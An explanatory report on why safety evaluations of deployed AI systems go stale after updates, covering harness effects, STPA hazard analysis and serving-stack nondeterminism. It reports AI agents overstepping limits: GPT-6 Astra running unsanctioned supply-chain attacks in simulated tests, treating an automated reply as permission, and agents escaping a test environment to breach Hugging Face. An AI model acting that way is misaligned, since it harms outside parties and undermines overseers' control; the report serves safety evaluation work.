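# Evaluating the safety of deployed AI systems across updates and supporting infrastructure

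## What a safety evaluation of a deployed system has to cover

A safety evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is meant to find out whether the system does something it must not do, and how often. Developers and outside bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, carry out these evaluations before a product is released. Much of the work concerns large language models, which are neural networks that generate text piece by piece and can also take actions when connected to other software. People usually use these models through a service that combines the network with instructions, filters, tools and servers, and the company that runs the service keeps changing all of these parts after the evaluation is over.

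An evaluation starts from a *safety property*, a statement of what a system must not do, or how often it may do it, under specified conditions. Examples are "the assistant never gives working instructions for making a nerve agent" and "during security work the agent attacks machines outside its assignment in fewer than one run in 10,000".

### One test, one configuration

In the simplest kind of test, the tester fixes the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds), runs a set of prompts through the model and reports the share of outputs that a scorer marks as failures. The scorer can be a person, a short program or a second language model. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia, Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines a test case as the specification of the inputs, the testing procedure and the expected outcomes.

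Readers of a headline failure rate tend to forget the test procedure behind it. Before running the model, the tester has to choose how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, how long the model may reason, which standing instructions come before the user's message, and which tools the model can call. These choices are part of a *configuration*, a complete specification of every part of the system at a given time. The test estimates $F(A)$, the rate at which the system fails in configuration $A$ on a particular population of prompts, as judged by a particular scorer.

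Testing more prompts reduces the sampling error in an estimated failure rate. If 1,000 independently drawn prompts produce no failures, the upper limit on the true rate is about 0.3 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. With 10,000 prompts and no failures, it falls to about 0.03 per cent. But however many prompts are used, the estimate applies only to the configuration the tester ran.

### The parts of a deployed system, and how they change

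The *deployed system* is the model together with everything that shapes its effects in use. The examples in the right-hand column are hypothetical.

| Part | What it does | A change to this part alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Determine how the network responds to a given input | The developer trains the model further on new conversations |
| Decoding settings | Govern the randomness of the output and the length of the reasoning | The default reasoning effort drops from high to medium |
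| Prompts | Give the model standing instructions | The operator adds a paragraph on medical questions |
| Filters | Block some inputs, outputs or actions, often by means of a separate classifier | The operator loosens the blocking threshold to cut false alarms |
| Routing | Sends each request to one of several models | Easy-looking requests now go to a cheaper model |
| Tools | Let the model search, run code or send messages | The agent gains access to a company's email |
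| Memory | Carries text over from earlier sessions | The system starts to keep notes on each user |
| Servers | Turn a request into an output (the *serving stack*, hardware and software together) | The provider moves to different chips |
| Human oversight | Approves actions and reviews flagged cases | Reviewers look at a sample where they used to look at everything |

Xia and colleagues give the example of a self-parking car, which can be unsafe even if its object-recognition model performs well, because safe parking also requires precise manoeuvring and obstacle avoidance. They distinguish guardrails that developers train into a model from guardrails outside it, and they want evaluators to measure how guardrails, tools and user interactions make the whole system's capabilities differ from the model's.

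An *update* is any change to the configuration, whether or not the weights change. Updates to the weights train the model further or replace it with another. Updates to the surrounding system change the prompts, filters, routing, tools, memory, servers or supervisors. Updates to the product surface change who can reach the system and how, for example by adding a voice mode, file uploads or a browser extension, or by releasing the system to ten times as many customers. A surface update can change the failure rate even if the system responds to every given prompt exactly as before, because new users send different prompts and use the answers differently. Some updates are silent, meaning that nobody outside the company can tie the change in behaviour to a named version and date.

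### From configuration A to configuration B

Anyone who holds an old test result therefore faces a question of inference. Given evidence for configuration $A$, what may one conclude about configuration $B$? In the notation above,

$$F(B) \le F(A) + |F(B) - F(A)|.$$

A test of $A$ bounds the first term of the inequality, but the second term, which is how far the update moved the failure rate, needs separate evidence. That evidence could be a fresh test of $B$, a mathematical bound on how far such a change can shift behaviour, or a good reason to think that the property does not depend on the part that changed. Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context, need such evidence whenever the system changes. Without it, the figure for $A$ is a guess about $B$, though perhaps a decent one.

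The second term can be very large even when the weights stay the same. In September 2026 ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning benchmarks, tested OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for the model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, published on the same day. The scores come from two different harnesses. A harness is the software that presents the game to the model and passes its moves back. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning state between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays usable.

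The headline pair also differs in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers. ARC Prize's full results allow a cleaner comparison.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

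At equal reasoning effort, changing the harness adds 36 to 81 percentage points to the score. The table also shows that the effect of effort depends on the harness. Effort changes the score by up to 45 points under the Standard harness, but by only about 3 under the Provider Adapter. Oddly, under the Standard harness, the score is higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort. An engineer who measured the effect of effort on one harness and assumed it was the same on the other would be badly wrong.

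A widely repeated comparison of Astra (99.9 per cent) with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (7.8 per cent) wrongly treated scores from different harnesses as comparable. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by TNW, which had itself printed the comparison, reports that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. OpenAI had already reported in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations was enough to triple Sol's score.

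ARC-AGI-3 measures capability, not safety. A puzzle-solving score could change by 40 points while the refusal rate stayed the same, so we can't use this example to estimate how much a change of harness would affect a safety property. It does show that a result can depend far more on the configuration than on the weights. That matters for safety whenever someone argues that a model is harmless because it failed a test of dangerous skill.

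### A test with the filters switched off

A second case from the same month concerns safety directly. On 28 September 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, which reports its tests of a pre-release version of the model. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people download and trust. AISI gave the model a cybersecurity exercise and watched for attacks on unauthorised targets. Other language models simulated the whole scenario, so no real machine was at risk. AISI also switched off the model's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity, to see what the model attempts without them. OpenAI gave a similar reason for switching off classifiers in another AISI evaluation, saying it was done to measure underlying capability.

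According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI then changed the prompt to explicitly limit the exercise to a list of local components, but Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets.

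In the public version, the rate of harm is roughly the rate at which the model attempts an attack multiplied by the share of attempts that the safeguards miss. AISI's figure of 29.2 per cent is evidence about the attempt rate in one family of scenarios. If the filters missed 1 per cent of attempts, attacks would get through in about 0.3 per cent of runs; if they missed 20 per cent, the figure would be nearly 6 per cent. These miss rates are invented, and the September test did not measure the actual rate. The multiplication is also a simplification, since a blocked agent may try another route. AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation, because the model may have behaved differently after it picked up signs that the environment was not real.

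The 29.2 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that the model's own training did not reliably prevent these attacks, and that protection in the public version depends heavily on the parts of the system around the model. It is not a failure rate for the product. Consistent with this, OpenAI wrote that safeguards for a model of this capability must cover both malicious users and unauthorised action by the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, reports significantly strengthened protections.

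A test by the developer, OpenAI, ranks Astra as better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol, the reverse of AISI's ranking. OpenAI built the evaluation after an incident in July 2026, when agents in one of its internal security tests broke out and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It checks whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and Astra in 0 per cent. Both rankings can be accurate, because the scenarios differ and perhaps the snapshots (fixed, identifiable versions of a model) do too. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. AISI's contrary results, published later that month, illustrate this.

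The same problem arose again in December, when AISI published its tests of GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. Both models solved it in every completed run, again with cyber safeguards disabled. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the released model has tighter safeguards, according to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. The reply included no measurement of either difference.

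Evaluators can also be mistaken about configuration $A$. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports AISI's finding that a misconfigured router in Zero Energy let the models reach protected internal services without first compromising the external machines, which gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. The range also had no human defenders, and one standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons. The result still has value, but a real network may differ in each of these respects.

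### Is safety a property of the model?

If results depend this much on the surroundings, testing models for safety may seem like a mistake, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) come close to that view in *AI safety is not a model property*. Their argument is mainly about misuse, and their example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to get people to open a malicious link or attachment. The text of a phishing email can be an ordinary request to open an attachment before a deadline. The malicious content is in the attachment, which the model isn't shown because the attacker controls what context it receives. Without that context, the model can only write such emails for everyone or refuse everyone, including marketers. The main defences therefore have to sit elsewhere, for instance in email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

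They find the same pattern in biology, where most of the questions an attacker would need to ask are about synthetic biology in general, and in disinformation, where accurate but misleading material can do more damage than falsehoods. They make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, where it makes sense to train the model to refuse. They also say that the argument applies less strongly to failures other than misuse, such as accidents and adversarial inputs.

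Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety interventions make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its context of use, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Since Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions and Cullen allows system-level measures, their remaining disagreement is over how common the exceptions are. The phishing argument barely applies to some failures. For example, an agent that attacks an out-of-scope server has often read the instructions that put the server out of scope. Because the agent already has the relevant context, the case for training the model itself to behave well is stronger there than it is for phishing emails.

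The dispute is vague unless "a property of the model" is defined. One workable definition is that a safety property belongs to the model if it holds in every configuration built around the same weights, and to the system if it holds in only some of them.

When a model lacks a dangerous capability because the developer removed the relevant material from its training data, nobody can bring the capability back by switching off a filter or rewording a prompt. Its absence is therefore the best candidate for a property of the model itself. But AISI reported in October 2026 that such data filtering is effective for open-weight protein models (models whose weights anyone can download) but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). A search tool might also supply what the weights lack. It is also hard to show that a capability is missing. In one ARC-AGI-3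 game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, and the models looked incapable of it until OpenAI changed the harness and GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. AISI has also found that raising the cap on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability. Evaluators therefore have to search seriously for a configuration in which a model can do something before they claim that it cannot.

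Suppose a system refuses to help with cyberattacks only because a classifier blocks the answer, while the model behind it would comply. The refusal is a property of the system. It disappears if an operator removes the classifier, even though the weights are unchanged, or if someone runs the weights elsewhere without the classifier. Narayanan and Kapoor are right in this case, and an evaluation of the model alone would give the wrong answer about the product.

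But a property that depends on the surrounding system can still survive model updates. The essay *AI Safety Is a Category Error* describes an application that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", a limit that holds however the developer retrains the model inside. A filter on a general assistant gives a much weaker guarantee, because it has to judge open-ended text and its accuracy depends on what the model sends it. A classifier that caught nearly all of an old model's harmful answers may miss a new model's if they are worded differently.

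Knowing where a property is located helps with the inference from $A$ to $B$ because it shows which updates could undermine the property. If a system is safe because it lacks a capability, new training or new tools could supply it. A refusal that depends on a filter could fail after any change to the filter, or after a change to the model that produces outputs the filter doesn't recognise.

### Two bodies of theory

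In safety engineering, systems theory holds that safety arises from interactions among parts, so inspecting each part separately cannot establish it. In a small example from AISI's September test, Astra often asked for permission before it attacked and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes the model treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking first is desirable, and an automated reply is a reasonable way to keep an unattended test running, but together they produced an approval that no person had given. The two older models never asked for permission, so the automated reply could not have had this effect with them. It became hazardous when the new model arrived, although the reply itself had not changed.

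Control theory is the mathematical study of how to keep a changing system where one wants it. A heated room illustrates its basic terms. The *state* is the information about the system at a given moment that matters for what happens next, such as the temperature of the room's air and walls. A *disturbance* is an influence that the designer does not choose, such as an open window. *Feedback* is a measurement of the system that affects the next action, and the *controller* is whatever chooses that action, in this case the thermostat. In a deployed AI system, the state might include the current settings and the contents of memory. A new trick for evading the filters that spreads among users would be a disturbance. The rate of flagged outputs would serve as feedback, and the controller would be the team or program that adjusts the filters in response. Control theorists can sometimes prove invariance,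 which guarantees that a system that starts in a safe state will remain in safe states. Barrier functions are one tool for such proofs. The proofs need a well-defined state and a description of how it changes, both of which are hard to obtain for a large language model.

The research programme called "AI control" studies how an operator can prevent serious harm even if the model is deliberately working against the operator, using safeguards such as monitoring and restrictions on what the model can do. AISI's work in the area includes adversarial tests of monitors that look for sabotage by AI coding agents. Despite its name, AI control is separate from control theory. The two fields overlap, since a monitor supplies feedback and a rule for shutting an agent down is a simple controller, but they produce different kinds of results. An AI control experiment might show that a particular monitor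 caught a certain share of sabotage attempts by a particular model, which is again evidence about one configuration. A theorem in control theory covers every system that meets its assumptions, so the difficulty is in checking whether a real system meets them.

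## Finding hazards in the whole system

Safety engineers who accept that accidents come from interactions still need a way to search for dangerous interactions in advance. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed an accident model for this purpose called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis method based on it. In STAMP, a system is safe as long as its behaviour stays within certain constraints, such as a maximum reactor pressure. An accident happens when the controllers, which may be people or programs, fail to enforce a constraint adequately. A broken part is only one possible reason for that failure.

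### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) analyses the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting the plant after maintenance and warming the reactors with ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst pellets inside, because scientists had once tested the combination and found it safe. The catalyst's composition had since changed, but nobody had repeated the test. The two substances reacted and gave off gas. An automatic protection system then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare that burns off waste gas. The pressure rose until the reactor exploded, even though every protective device had worked as designed.

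The original catalyst test was sound, but it was done on configuration $A$, and Shell was now running configuration $B$. Other Shell sites had already had similar incidents without an explosion, so the company could have known that the old result no longer held.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives a milder example from Washington State, where an anti-theft device that improved rental cars created a hazard for the ferry system. A rental company fitted its cars with a device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled them during the crossing. Nobody could drive them off, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

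Older methods search for failures. In a fault tree, for example, the analyst writes the accident at the top and works down through the combinations of component failures that could produce it, joined by AND and OR. If each failure has a known probability, the analyst can calculate the probability of the accident. Suppose that an output filter misses 1 per cent of harmful answers and a monitor misses 5 per cent. The share that both miss is

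$$P(\text{filter misses}) \times P(\text{monitor misses} \mid \text{filter misses}).$$

If the misses are independent, this share is 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05 per cent. But if a new model words its harmful answers in a way that neither safeguard detects, the monitor may miss everything that the filter misses. The share would then rise to 1 per cent, twenty times as much, even if the filter is no worse than before. An analyst can add a shared cause like this to the tree only if they think of it.

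Leveson and Thomas trace the difficulty to the older methods' assumptions that parts behave the same alone as they do together and that no feedback loops connect them. These assumptions suited electromechanical equipment. But when software causes harm, it has usually done what its developers intended in a situation where that was dangerous, and has seldom failed the way a valve does.

### The four steps

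STPA begins with the losses that the people responsible want to prevent, such as death or the leak of private data. The analyst next identifies the *hazards*, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. For example, two aircraft flying too close together is a hazard, but whether they collide also depends on the weather and on luck. The analyst then restates each hazard as a constraint, such as requiring aircraft to keep a minimum distance apart. Leveson and Thomas advise limiting the list to about seven to ten hazards and leaving out component faults, because an analyst who starts with "brake failure" tends to overlook other ways braking can go wrong.

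The second step is to draw a diagram of the *control structure*, showing each controller, the actions it can take and the feedback it receives. Every controller acts on a *process model*, which is its representation of the current state of whatever it controls. For a person this is a belief, and for a program it may be a few stored values. At Moerdijk, the operators believed that the catalyst did not react, and this belief was part of their process model.

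In the third step the analyst goes through every control action and asks when it would be unsafe. There are four types, which the handbook illustrates with an aircraft's automatic brake:

- The controller does not give the action. The autobrake stays off during the landing roll.
- The controller gives the action when it is unsafe. The autobrake engages during a normal take-off.
- The action comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order. The autobrake engages too long after touchdown.
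- The action stops too soon or lasts too long. The autobrake releases before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

The fourth step looks for *loss scenarios*, the reasons these things might happen. Some explain why a controller would take an unsafe action, for instance because its feedback was late. Others explain how a correct action could have no effect.

### An assistant, worked through

A hypothetical office assistant answers questions, reads the user's files and sends email. The company behind it wants to prevent injuries and exposure of private data, so it identifies two hazards: the assistant gives out instructions for making a dangerous substance (H1), or it sends information to someone without the user's authorisation (H2).

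The release team is at the top of the control structure. It chooses the model, the filter's threshold and the tool permissions, and it can roll any of them back. Its feedback is test results and reports from the monitoring team. The monitoring team can suspend the email tool or a user's account, using a log of tool calls and automatic alerts as its feedback. Below the two teams, the input filter passes or blocks each request. It receives the text of the request but no information about what the model then does. The model produces answers and calls tools, and its feedback is the conversation and the tools' results. The tools act on the user's files and mail.

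The filter's engineers collected thousands of requests, recorded which ones led the model then in use to give a harmful answer, and set the threshold to block those while letting through as many others as possible. The threshold therefore depends on how the old model behaved, although the filter's code doesn't record this.

| Update | Unsafe control action | Constraint | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model replaces the old one | Not given: the filter lets through a request that the old model could not answer and the new one can (H1) | The release team must retune the filter on a model's own answers before that model serves users | *Filter test*: send harmful requests, including those the old model failed on, through the filter and new model together; count the harmful answers |
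| New standing instructions tell the model to ask fewer questions | Given when unsafe: the model sends an email when the user wanted only a draft (H2) | The email tool must send only after the user has confirmed the text and recipient | *Email test*: make ambiguous requests and count unconfirmed emails; also call the tool directly without a confirmation and check that it refuses |
| The assistant can work on ten tasks at once | Too late: the monitoring team suspends the email tool after most of the messages have gone out (H2) | The assistant must not be able to send more than 20 messages in the time the team needs to respond | *Suspension test*: stage a harmful run with dummy mailboxes and count the messages sent before suspension |
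| The assistant gains a memory | Stopped too soon: the release team ends its extra review after a week, before users' memories have filled up (H1, H2) | The release team must continue the extra review until it has covered a set number of sessions with long memories | *Memory test*: load several months of notes, repeat the other tests and compare the failure rates |

Simple arithmetic explains the third row. If the team takes 10 minutes to respond and the assistant sends two messages a minute, 20 messages go out before the suspension. With ten tasks running in parallel at that rate, 200 go out, so the constraint no longer holds even though the team responds just as quickly.

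One loss scenario for the first row is the outdated threshold, which persists because the control structure includes no feedback to the filter's engineers about how the new model answers. In another, even a perfectly tuned filter misses a dangerous request because the request is inside a file that the assistant opens with a tool, and the filter checks only what the user types. The filter must therefore also check text that comes in through tools, a constraint that the table alone would not have produced.

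### Which tests an update makes stale

The same analysis shows which old results an evaluator can keep. For each test $t$, let $D(t)$ be the set of parts that can affect the result, including any part that somebody used to calibrate another. Let $C$ be the set of parts that an update changes. The test is stale if the two sets overlap:

$$D(t) \cap C \neq \varnothing.$$

| Test | Parts it depends on |
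|---|---|
| Filter test | Filter, model, standing instructions |
| Email test | Model, standing instructions, email tool |
| Suspension test | Model, standing instructions, email tool, alert rules, monitoring team |
| Memory test | Memory and all of the above |

Decoding settings and servers belong in every row, since they can affect any output. If the release team changes only the filter's threshold, it has to repeat the filter and memory tests but can keep the results of the other two. If the company halves the monitoring team, the suspension test result is out of date even though the software hasn't changed. After a switch to a new model, all four tests have to be repeated, so the method saves no testing for the largest updates.

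The filter's calibration is easy to overlook because a dependency chart drawn from the code would show no link from the model to the filter. An engineer relying on that chart would keep the old measurements of the filter's accuracy after a model swap. The rule also depends on a complete control structure, because engineers will miss a retest if the diagram lacks the arrow that calls for it. Leveson suggests writing down the assumptions behind a hazard analysis and watching for changes in them. At Moerdijk, a routine check for changes in the catalyst's composition could have given warning.

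### A coding agent, and the walls around it

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to an AI coding agent inside a generic frontier AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents, including safety frameworks and system cards. One of their eight hazards is that the safeguards do not match the capabilities or autonomy of the model in use. The corresponding constraint requires the company to prevent this mismatch and, if prevention fails, to detect it and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover.

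One unsafe control action on their list is an oversight team's shutting down an agent too late, after it has produced harmful output. This can happen even when every component does its job. The team may recognise the danger in time but be delayed by a slow approval procedure, or the warning may sit in a queue.

A companion method, FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), examines how normal variation in people's work can add up to a dangerous state. Carlucci and colleagues used it to identify a possible hazard they call a "model swap discontinuity". When the company upgrades the agent, its behaviour changes overnight, but the monitoring is still calibrated to the previous model. The filter in the worked example had the same problem. They contrast this sudden change with a slow drift, in which staff grant more and more exceptions to the permission rules and remove alerts that have never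 caught anything. Both patterns are hypotheses about real companies. Confirming either would take internal data, because the public record describes only how the work is supposed to be done.

They also note that developers' published frameworks describe isolating agents in sandboxes, which limit what an agent can reach, but do not specify who writes and maintains the policy that a sandbox enforces. Someone may well do this internally. If nobody does, each exception to the policy can look reasonable when it is granted, but no one checks their combined effect.

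OpenAI's security test of July 2026 is a clear example of a false assumption about such an environment. The test depended on agents inside the environment being unable to reach outside systems, but they breached Hugging Face. Isolation depends on the infrastructure, so a model's record of refusing harmful requests cannot establish it. Engineers can check part of it without a model by confirming that an ordinary program inside the environment cannot contact a machine outside. They need to repeat this check whenever the network settings change. They also need to re-examine the isolation when they introduce a new model, because a more capable agent may find a gap that neither the program nor the old agent exposed.

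OpenAI's later evaluation tests whether models stay within their authorised target, but a model could score perfectly on it even if the environment leaked. AISI's misconfigured router in Zero Energy was a smaller error of the same type, because the testers were wrong about how their own network was set up.

### Turning STPA on an STPA tool

Several groups now use language models to carry out parts of STPA, which raises the question of what happens when a tool's model changes. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to the class of AI-assisted safety tools, using their own tool as the main example. They call this a meta-STPA. The controllers in their analysis were the language model, a set of automatic validators, a voting procedure that compares several models' analyses, a gate that blocks faulty reports from being exported, and the engineer on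 call.

Two of the hazards are about updates. The model or its version can change silently between runs, so an engineer could compare two analyses without knowing that different models wrote them. The tool's "constitution", a list of written rules that goes into the model's prompt, can also change without any record. The resulting constraints require the tool to log the exact model identifier for every step and to store a short fingerprint of the constitution, called a hash, that changes if anyone edits the text. In all, the analysis produced eight governance rules, each tied to a specific piece of the tool's code, and 21 rules on how to write a good analysis.

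Tetteh and colleagues then had language models run STPA on a description of the tool and checked whether they arrived at the eight rules. A program searched the models' output for key phrases.

| System analysed | Models | Rules in the prompt | Governance rules found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own tool | Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | All 29 | 8 of 8 |
| Their own tool | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | All 29 | 3 of 8 |
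| Their own tool | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | None | 6 of 8 |
| A code-review assistant | Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | All 29 | 8 of 8 |
| Three hardware systems, such as an emergency brake | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | All 29 | 0 of 8 on each |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks because the prompt already contained the eight rules, several of which are instructions to report the hazard in question. The hardware result helps by showing that the weaker models did not simply repeat the rules for every system. The run without any rules is more persuasive still, though the tool's description included some of its safeguards, such as the audit log. The code-review assistant's description included neither logging nor version records, but its prompt contained the rules. None of these runs removed both the rules and the hints in the description.

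The reruns also overturned one of the group's own early results, which had suggested that the models found more of the governance rules as the constitution grew stronger, with a jump to full coverage at the strongest. The researchers reported that the jump disappeared when they repeated the experiment with fixed settings. Over three repeats without any rules, the weaker pair found an average of 4.7 of the eight (standard deviation 1.5), so even the 6 in the table is partly luck.

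In a separate experiment on behaviour, the researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad safety analysis, such as invented standards, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. Adding the 21 analysis rules raised the mean score from 1.03 to 1.85. Adding the eight governance rules as well made no detectable difference, which is unsurprising because rules about logging and version records take effect in the code around the model. No practising safety engineer has independently scored any of the output, and the key-phrase program's scores agreed only moderately with those of a language model acting as judge (a kappa of 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

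### Cost, judgement and missing probabilities

STPA has a longer record outside AI, but there too it has been compared with other methods less often than its reputation suggests. Leveson and Thomas wrote in 2018 that in every evaluation STPA had found all the scenarios that older methods found, and more, at much lower cost. Leveson was more cautious in 2026, writing that very few comparisons with HAZOP (a method in which a team asks what would follow from each deviation, such as "no flow" in a pipe) had been scientific, and that many used inexperienced STPA teams or very simple systems. In the best comparison she cites, at a fertiliser plant, an expert HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement for a gas valve that contributed to a hydrogen fire. This is good evidence that a thorough conventional analysis can overlook an important interaction, but weaker evidence of how often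 STPA would catch one. Leveson also invented STPA, so she is not a neutral judge.

The published measurements for language models concern the quality of the analysis. Neither Carlucci and colleagues nor Tetteh and colleagues measured whether a deployed system caused less harm after undergoing STPA.

The most practical complaint about STPA is how much work it takes. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that a small system with 20 control actions can generate 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios, since each control action has four ways to be unsafe and each of those has four types of scenario. The growth is proportional, at 16 scenarios per control action, although they call it exponential. That is still a lot of work for a team that ships an update every week. An evaluator can reduce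 it by starting with a coarse control structure and, after an update, reanalyzing only the control loops that the update affects.

Language models can do some of the work under supervision. Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite two earlier evaluations in which about half or fewer of the generated items were correct. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT analyse an emergency braking system and an electricity management system that human experts had already analysed. They judged ChatGPT inadequate on its own, but found that experts who worked with it interactively might do better than experts alone. Those models are old now, and the error rates have probably fallen.

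Dependence on the analyst is harder to remove. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts working from the same documents would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They reply that STPA makes the judgements visible, so a reviewer can dispute a particular arrow or a missing controller. This is a fair answer as long as somebody reviews the analysis. Automation doesn't remove the variation either. Tetteh and colleagues got an average of 183 unsafe control actions per system from Claude Sonnet 4 and 45 from GPT-4o on the same three hardware systems.

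STPA also produces no probabilities. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts it to control policies that a neural network learns by trial and error, notes that STPA is a worst-case method. Leveson defends this by defining risk by the strength of the controls instead of the likelihood of failures. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their hazards because the public record contains no frequencies to rank them by, and they think invented numbers would mislead. An analyst can still order the results by the severity of the losses linked to them.

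The objection rules out using STPA to show that a failure is rare, for example that an agent attacks out-of-scope machines in fewer than one run in 10,000. Someone has to measure that rate, and analysts can use STPA to identify the configurations and situations in which to measure it.

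## How serving infrastructure changes behaviour when the weights stay the same

Two servers with identical copies of a model's weights can answer the same prompt differently, and a single server can give different answers a minute apart with every setting unchanged. These differences arise in the serving stack. The measured effect on refusals ranges from almost nothing to a near-total collapse, depending largely on how the operator has rounded the model's numbers.

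### The path of a request

A request first reaches a router, which sends it to a group of servers called a pool. Pools can use different chips and settings. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon, Nvidia and Google chips, according to *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025). A change in routing can therefore move users to a differently configured system even if nobody has changed the servers.

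The server usually runs several waiting requests through the network together, as a *batch*, because this uses the chip far more efficiently. Batch size depends on how busy the service is.

A server runs a model using numbers of limited precision, typically 16 bits each. Many operators round them further to save memory, which is called quantization. Small programs called *kernels* do the arithmetic, and two kernels for the same operation may round at different points. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, compared two kernels for 8-bit models that vLLM, a widely used serving program, can use interchangeably. With the same model, prompts and graphics card, the kernels produced different text on all eight prompts, at each of three model sizes. They agreed on all eight after Chen restricted the model's scaling factors to powers of two, which removes the difference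 in rounding. Chen also planted five kinds of plausible fault in the kernels' final scaling step. A suite of conformance checks missed four of them completely, because the changes they made to outputs were within the suite's tolerance. The comparison covered text in general, so it doesn't show how often switching kernels changes whether a model refuses a request.

The network scores every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and a sampling routine picks one. The server adds that token to the text and runs the network again for the next one. When the temperature setting is zero, the routine always picks the token with the highest score, and at higher temperatures it sometimes picks others. A bug or a new default in this routine changes the text even when the network's scores are the same.

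A filter that is a neural network has its own batches, numerical precision and kernels, so its decisions on borderline text can change for the same reasons the model's outputs can.

### Why a sum depends on other people's requests

Computers store most fractional numbers in *floating-point* form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so rounding can make a total depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 4 to 1230 gives 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. If the computer adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 rounds to 1240.

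A language model computes many long sums. When the batch is large, a kernel can assign whole sums to each of the chip's cores. With a small batch this would leave cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial totals. This changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding. A user's result therefore depends slightly on how many other people are using the service.

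Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) sets out this explanation and rejects a more common one, that the cores finish in an unpredictable order. The company, an AI developer, repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got an identical result each time. A server also returns the same output when given an identical batch, but a user cannot control what else is in the batch.

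With most kernels, the size and shape of a batch affect a model's answers, but the content of the other requests does not. LLM.int8(), a common method of running models in 8 bits, is an exception. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, found that the answers of models using it depend on which items share a batch. In six small models, rearranging the batch changed 57 to 119 per cent as many answers as rounding to 8 bits did.

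Most of these numerical differences are too small to affect the text. Let $m$ be the gap between the highest score and the runner-up, and let $\varepsilon$ be the change that rounding makes to that gap. At temperature zero the server picks the other token only if

$$m + \varepsilon < 0.$$

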